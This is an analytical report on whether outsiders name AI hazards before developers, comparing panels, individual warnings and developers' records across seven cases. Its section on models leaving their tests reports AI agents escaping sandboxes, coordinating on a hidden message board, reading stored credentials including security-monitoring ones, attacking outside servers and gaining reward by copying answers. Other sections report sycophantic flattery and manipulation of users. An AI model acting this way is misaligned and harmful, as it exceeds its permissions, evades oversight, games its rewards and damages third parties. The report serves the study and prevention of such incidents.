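The formula also assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. Suppose a system has 200 hazards, 50 easy to find and 150 hard. Each team has an 80% chance of listing any easy hazard and a 10% chance of listing any hard one. On average, each lists 40 easy hazards and 15 hard ones, or 55 in total. The lists share 32 easy hazards (50 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 1.5 hard ones (150 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 33.5 in total. The formula gives 55 × 55 ÷ 33.5, or about 90 hazards, less than half the true number. The teams would conclude that they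 had about 14 left to find, when they had more than 120.

Some hazards may be impossible for either team to find, such as those outside the diagram in the warfarin study. They don't affect the overlap, so the formula's estimate doesn't include them.

The estimated total can also be too high. If one team consists of chemists and the other of teachers, they will tend to list different hazards because they know different things, so their lists will overlap less. This matters when a developer compares its own staff's list with one from outsiders it chose for their different knowledge. A small overlap still shows that each list is missing a great deal, provided that the items are real hazards. A large overlap is harder to interpret, because the two groups may just think alike.

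### A fair test for AI

These studies suggest how a developer could find out whether outsiders name hazards that its own team has missed.

The safety team would first list every hazard it knows of, in enough detail for a stranger to judge what each entry covers, and note which existing tests would detect it. It would then date the list and give it to a party outside the company, such as a government testing institute, to keep sealed. Sealing the list guards against hindsight. It also addresses a reasonable worry about publishing ways to misuse a model, because only a few people would ever have to read the list.

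Next, an outside panel would produce its own list in an open round, without seeing the sealed one. Panel members would need the same information about the model as the staff had, or the test would mainly measure which group had better access. They would also need their own facilitators and the freedom to go beyond the company's description of its product.

To measure what an outside panel adds, a second team of the developer's own staff should do the same task with the same number of people and the same amount of time. The two warfarin teams came from the same service and had the same mix of jobs, yet each listed dozens of risks that the other did not. If an outside panel adds 40 hazards to a developer's list, another group of employees might have added 40 too, so the benefit of consulting outsiders is any hazards they find beyond those a second staff team would find.

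People who attended none of the meetings would then compare the lists without knowing who wrote which entry. In the warfarin study, the two researchers who matched the risks had also watched both workshops. At least two people should judge each pair of entries independently, and the published results should include a strict and a generous count of matches. The judges could also check each hazard against the developer's existing tests.

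The last step is to follow up on a date fixed in advance, perhaps two years later. Someone who has not seen the lists would record which hazards had caused harm or appeared in tests. The organisers would then open the lists and count hits, misses and false alarms. The misses would include hazards that no group had named, which the conservation review left out. Health researchers have already used other people's records as a benchmark. *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity* (Packer, Fung and Stevens, 2012) assessed how well the National Horizon Scanning Centre identified new drugs, using databases kept by its users and foreign partners.

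If the developer acts on a warning, the harm may never happen, and the panel would seem to have been wrong. To avoid this, the developer could test the current model for each new hazard before fixing anything, and count the hazard as confirmed if the model fails. This would not work for slow effects on society, where the developer may have no choice but to wait.

One company would probably have too few results to settle the question. The health study included only seven important technologies, so its interval ran from 36% to 92%. If several developers pooled their results and the panels had named 28 of 40 hazards that later proved real, the interval would run from about 55% to 82%. The developers would have to agree on the procedure beforehand, including what counts as a match.

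The best-known AI exercises, such as the MIT panel and the Oxford workshop, had no sealed list from a developer to compare with their results. The warfarin study came closer to a fair test than any of them. Its workshops took a single day, and it had two independent lists and a record of earlier incidents to check them against.

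## Were the hazards that surprised AI developers named by outsiders first?

Outsiders named a few of these hazards first. A Danish psychiatrist warned that chatbots could feed delusions about two years before OpenAI acknowledged the problem, and consumer groups warned about sexual images from Grok almost five months before its deepfakes led to renewed calls for official action. Neither warning came from a panel, scan or workshop. Developers' own researchers had already described several other hazards, but nobody had turned that knowledge into a test or stopped the work in time.

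### How to choose the cases

Someone who searches long enough can find an old prediction of almost anything, so the rule for choosing cases has to be set first. A hazard qualifies if it led a major developer to change a product, a test practice or a safety framework between 2023 and 2026. Dated documents then have to show who named it, when the developer named it and when it caused harm or a near miss. A warning counts as specific if a tester could have written a test from it.

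This rule leaves out warnings that developers never acted on and hazards that nobody has noticed yet. The cases are also among the best known of the period, not a complete set, so they can't show how often outsiders are right.

### Chatbots and delusions

In August 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots could cause delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of touch with reality. He reasoned that a chatbot feels like a person even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this contradiction might feed false beliefs. In one of his invented examples, a person stays up all night with a chatbot and becomes convinced they have found a way to save the planet.

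Østergaard later called this guesswork, but a tester could have used it by writing messages from such a person and checking whether the chatbot agreed with them. There was also an early hint from a real case. In July 2023, a British court heard that a Replika chatbot had encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen. The judge later concluded that he had become psychotic.

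Press reports of users with chatbot-related delusions multiplied in the spring and summer of 2025. That August, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In October, more than two years after Østergaard's editorial, it added mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

How much harm chatbots have done is less certain. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have worked new technologies into their delusions for over a century, so some patients might have become ill anyway, with different beliefs. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, one of the first clinical reports to include what the chatbot wrote, describes a man who was using it to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot treated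 his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, which may well have made his delusions worse, but the drug is an obvious alternative cause of the illness.

Research is still at an early stage. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles, six of them conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots with simulated users whose messages became increasingly delusional. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and did worse when the user only hinted at the delusions. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* makes no causal claims.

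Østergaard predicted the outcome more accurately than the mechanism. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with features of the chatbot, such as hallucination (inventing facts) and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users and agree with them). A developer who had read only the editorial might have tried to make its chatbot seem less human, when making it less agreeable could have helped more.

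Of the seven cases, this is the strongest example of an outsider naming the hazard first. But a single specialist thought of it without a panel, and no public document shows whether anyone at OpenAI had considered the danger before 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

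AI developers already knew about sycophancy. Anthropic researchers had measured it in language models in December 2022. In October 2023, a team led by Anthropic reported that people who rate chatbot answers sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so training on their ratings can make a model more sycophantic. OpenAI later suspected a very similar problem with the update, which had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. It thought this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

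Before the launch, OpenAI's staff had three main sources of evidence about how the model behaved. The first was automated tests, which generally had good results, although none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The second was a small trial in which users seemed to like the new version, but such a trial can't detect flattery, because people often enjoy it. The third was a group of expert testers, some of whom said the model "felt" slightly off.

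These testers were OpenAI's own staff, experienced model designers who chat with each new version before release in what the company calls "vibe checks". They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The company also said that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and that its ongoing research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process. An outside panel that named sycophancy would have told OpenAI nothing new. A panel might still have helped by explaining why a vague feeling about tone mattered, especially if it had included someone who treats people in crisis. But OpenAI reserved outside red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new features, and expected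 this update to be fairly subtle.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, allow behaviour problems to block a release even when the metrics look good, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. OpenAI has not published how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, so it is harder to judge how much weight their doubts deserved in April.

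### Sexual images from Grok

On 4 August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode. The next day, Jess Weatherbed of *The Verge* reported that it had produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity.

Fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety groups wrote to US state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission on 14 August. Their letter, Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), includes the results of a test three days earlier. Grok Imagine's spicy mode was not available for uploaded real photos, but it would animate generated images, which could closely resemble real people. The groups warned that xAI could remove the limit on real photos at any moment, which would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

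By early January 2026, users were getting Grok to make sexual images from photos of real people. MLex's *Groups urge US, state action after X's Grok produces sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026) reported on 5 January that the federation and 15 other groups had renewed their call for action. Later, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI about reports that people had used Grok to "nudify" real people, including children. The attorneys general acknowledged that xAI had recently taken steps to limit the problem but asked it to do more, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*.

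The groups' warning was unusually specific. They named the product, the safeguard against abuse and what would happen without it. They were writing about videos, and much of the later abuse involved edited still pictures, but testing for one problem would probably have revealed the other.

xAI had very likely thought of the hazard already, because an employee had advertised in July that the videos could include nudity, and face-swapped pornography had been a public problem since 2017. The groups also wrote to law enforcement instead of xAI, so their letter is better evidence that outsiders warned regulators than that a developer received advice and rejected it.

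### Manipulation in Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework on 22 September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, say the addition builds on the company's own research into how AI systems manipulate people. They do not mention an accident or outside warning as a reason for it.

The dates support part of this account. DeepMind researchers included manipulation of users in their 2021 taxonomy of language-model risks. Going by the version dates in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company left it out of the first version in May 2024 and again in February 2025. The framework therefore covered the hazard almost four years after the researchers named it.

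Outsiders had raised harmful manipulation in the meantime. Participants in the OECD discussion of October 2022 listed mass manipulation, though DeepMind staff were present. The EU Code of Practice of July 2025 also specifies harmful manipulation. The framework changed about two months later, so the Code may have affected the timing even if it was not the source of the idea.

OpenAI, by contrast, tracked persuasion as a severe risk in its first framework in December 2023 and dropped the category in April 2025. Both companies had thought of the hazard, but they decided differently about whether to list it as a severe risk.

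One reason to wait is that manipulation is hard to measure. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. The researchers told AI models to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a single test can't show whether a model is manipulative in general.

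In April 2026, Google still called its warning level for manipulation exploratory. The level concerns people who misuse a model to change others' beliefs on a large scale. It would not include a chatbot that draws one user into a delusion without anyone intending it, so adding "manipulation" to the list did not cover the danger Østergaard described.

### Models that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit flaws in software. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before learning who was responsible, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models had done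 it.

OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), about a month before 27 June an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. The people on call decided they did not need to stop the test.

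The agents then ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward.

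Breaking out of a test was not new either. OpenAI itself had reported in September 2024 that its o1 model got around a broken hacking exercise by exploiting a mistake in the test's setup. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside OpenAI.

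After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its test environments were supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran them, had left a connection open. Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had made contact with by the time of the announcement had not noticed the break-ins.

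Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026. It also widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It withdrew part of its first explanation. In July, it had suggested that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue, and that they were willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. It had described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports on its models.

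Anthropic found that its staff had never thought to try a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. It said its testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. This is the best-documented of these cases in which a developer missed a hazard, but Irregular, the outside specialist, had missed it too. The useful outside information came from a rival's account of its own accident.

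People from other fields might have helped earlier. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit the safety of nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, and that OpenAI's test environment was not truly sealed because it was connected to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf said this after the attack, so it doesn't count as a warning, but an engineer from a nuclear plant could have raised this kind of objection at a planning meeting.

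Both companies then changed how they test. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's changes through the end of August, and Anthropic has since described closer monitoring, better-protected test environments and new requirements for outside partners.

### What developers' own teams reported first

Developers have an advantage in detecting misuse of their products because they can see activity that outsiders can't. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, and that the company improved its detection tools afterwards.

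Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. An outside panel could not have found these operations without access to the company's records. However, the team that looks for misuse wrote the report, so it leaves out any misuse that the team overlooked.

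Detecting an attack is also different from naming the hazard. The 2018 report from the Oxford workshop described automated hacking seven years before Anthropic caught someone doing it on this scale. Sycophancy is a better example of an internal team identifying a hazard early, because Anthropic's researchers measured the behaviour more than two years before it embarrassed OpenAI.

### The AI disinformation forecast for 2024

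Some outside warnings were too strong or came too early. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published that January, drew on a survey of about 1,490 experts, who ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. In the survey, 53% chose AI-generated false information as a likely cause of a global crisis in 2024. The forum linked the risk to the elections due in many countries.

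Developers shared the concern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that AI's ability to manipulate and persuade people was among his greatest worries, with an election coming the next year. Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI set its image generator to refuse requests for pictures of real people, including candidates.

Some people did try to use AI to influence elections. In January 2024, for example, voters in New Hampshire received calls that faked President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. But researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of the British, French or European elections. They reached a similar conclusion about the US presidential election, but warned that they lacked good data on how such material affects voters. Meta said that AI content made up less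 than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections that year.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. For many of the deceptive ones, people could have made something equally misleading without AI at little cost. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had expected this. They argued in October 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were overblown, partly because false stories were already plentiful and the number of people who wanted to read them limited their effect.

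The forecasters can reply that their warnings made the problem smaller. OpenAI said that in the month before the election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the main US candidates. Nobody knows how many of those requests came from people who wanted to deceive voters, or how many people used another tool instead. The warnings probably prevented some fakes, but AI content made up only a small share of the misinformation that fact-checkers found, which suggests that the original fear was also exaggerated.

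### The dates side by side

The table gives early dated warnings, and an even earlier one may exist for any of these hazards.

| Hazard | Early warning | Who gave it | Developer's own statement | Harm or near miss | Could a tester have used the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots reinforcing delusions | August 2023 | One psychiatrist | OpenAI, August 2025 | Many press reports by mid-2025 | Yes |
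| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | December 2022 | Anthropic's researchers | OpenAI staff discussed it before launch | April 2025 | Yes |
| Sexual images from Grok | August 2025 | A journalist, then 15 campaign groups | xAI employee advertised nudity, July 2025 | By January 2026 | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | 2021 | DeepMind's researchers | The same document | None cited when Google added it | Only roughly |
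| Models leaving their tests | September 2024 | OpenAI | The same document | January to July 2026 | Yes, for the general behaviour |
| Cyberattacks run mostly by AI | February 2018 | Oxford workshop report | Anthropic, November 2025, for the actual attack | Autumn 2025 | Only roughly |
| AI disinformation in the 2024 elections | May 2023 | OpenAI's chief executive, then an expert survey | The same testimony | Isolated fakes, no measured effect on results | Only roughly |

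Outsiders gave the earliest listed warning for three of the seven hazards: delusions, Grok's images and AI-run cyberattacks. The cyberattacks are a weak example because OpenAI and DeepMind employees attended the Oxford workshop and helped produce the ideas. For the other two, public documents don't show that the developer's staff had failed to think of the danger.

### Panels compared with individuals

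Only warnings from a panel, scan or workshop count as evidence that structured methods work, and the ones in these cases were broad. The Oxford workshop covered automated hacking and the OECD discussion covered mass manipulation, and employees of AI developers took part in both. The World Economic Forum's survey asked respondents to rate a fixed list of risks that included AI disinformation, and its forecast for 2024 looks too high.

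The two most useful outside warnings came from Østergaard, who knew how delusions develop, and from the campaign groups, which had tried the product. Each had looked closely at one kind of harm, whereas an expert panel usually covers a whole field in a few sessions. A panel that included a psychiatrist might have produced Østergaard's warning, but it might also have dropped the warning after other members gave it a low score.

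This comparison favors individuals, because thousands of people publish opinions about AI and someone looking back can pick out the one who was right. A panel publishes a single list, so its mistakes are easier to see. To compare them fairly, a researcher would need to collect everything that psychiatrists or campaign groups warned about in 2023 and count the false alarms. The panels could also have done better than these cases suggest, since many never publish their full lists.

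### Not seeing and not acting

A developer may miss a hazard because nobody on its staff has thought of it, or it may fail to act on a warning from someone who noticed it. An outside search for new hazards can fix the first problem but does much less for the second, because it would only add another warning to those the developer had already set aside.

OpenAI's two cases are mainly failures to act. Before the GPT-4o update, its staff knew about sycophancy and some testers had doubts. Before the Hugging Face attack, a team had seen agents going online and a security tool had raised an alert. The Grok case also looks like a failure to act, or a deliberate choice. Anthropic's incidents involved both a lack of knowledge and a failure to act. Nobody knew that the connection was open, but the company had already seen its models behave recklessly.

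Google's delay over manipulation is harder to classify. Its researchers had seen the hazard and were studying it, and a company can reasonably wait until it knows how to measure a hazard. Four years is a long wait, but Google has not reported any severe harm of this kind from its models during that time.

Failures to act may only seem more common. They leave alerts and messages that investigators can find later, while a hazard nobody thought of leaves no record. Hindsight also makes the ignored warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI said this about its own report, noting that the early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". A security team receives many alerts, and the staff on call in June did not know which one would matter.

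A developer needs people who know different things so that it doesn't miss hazards. It also needs a named person who must answer each warning by a deadline and has the authority to stop a launch or a test, so that warnings aren't ignored. OpenAI's new rule that doubts about a model's behaviour can block a release addresses this second problem.

### What private records could settle

For most of these hazards, the companies hold the documents that would show what staff knew. OpenAI's may become available first. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena over the Hugging Face attack and that other states had asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. Those documents could show who saw the June alert and why they let the test continue.

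METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents under an agreement that gives it access to records from outside the period of the attacks and lets employees share confidential information. METR could therefore check whether anyone at Anthropic had asked about the internet connection before July.

The two cases in which outsiders look best are also the least documented. If someone at OpenAI suggested testing for delusions in 2023 and was turned down, the company saw the hazard Østergaard warned about but did not act on it. The attorneys general have asked xAI for specific information about Grok, but its answers would show whether staff objected to the product before the campaign groups did only if they included messages from before August 2025.
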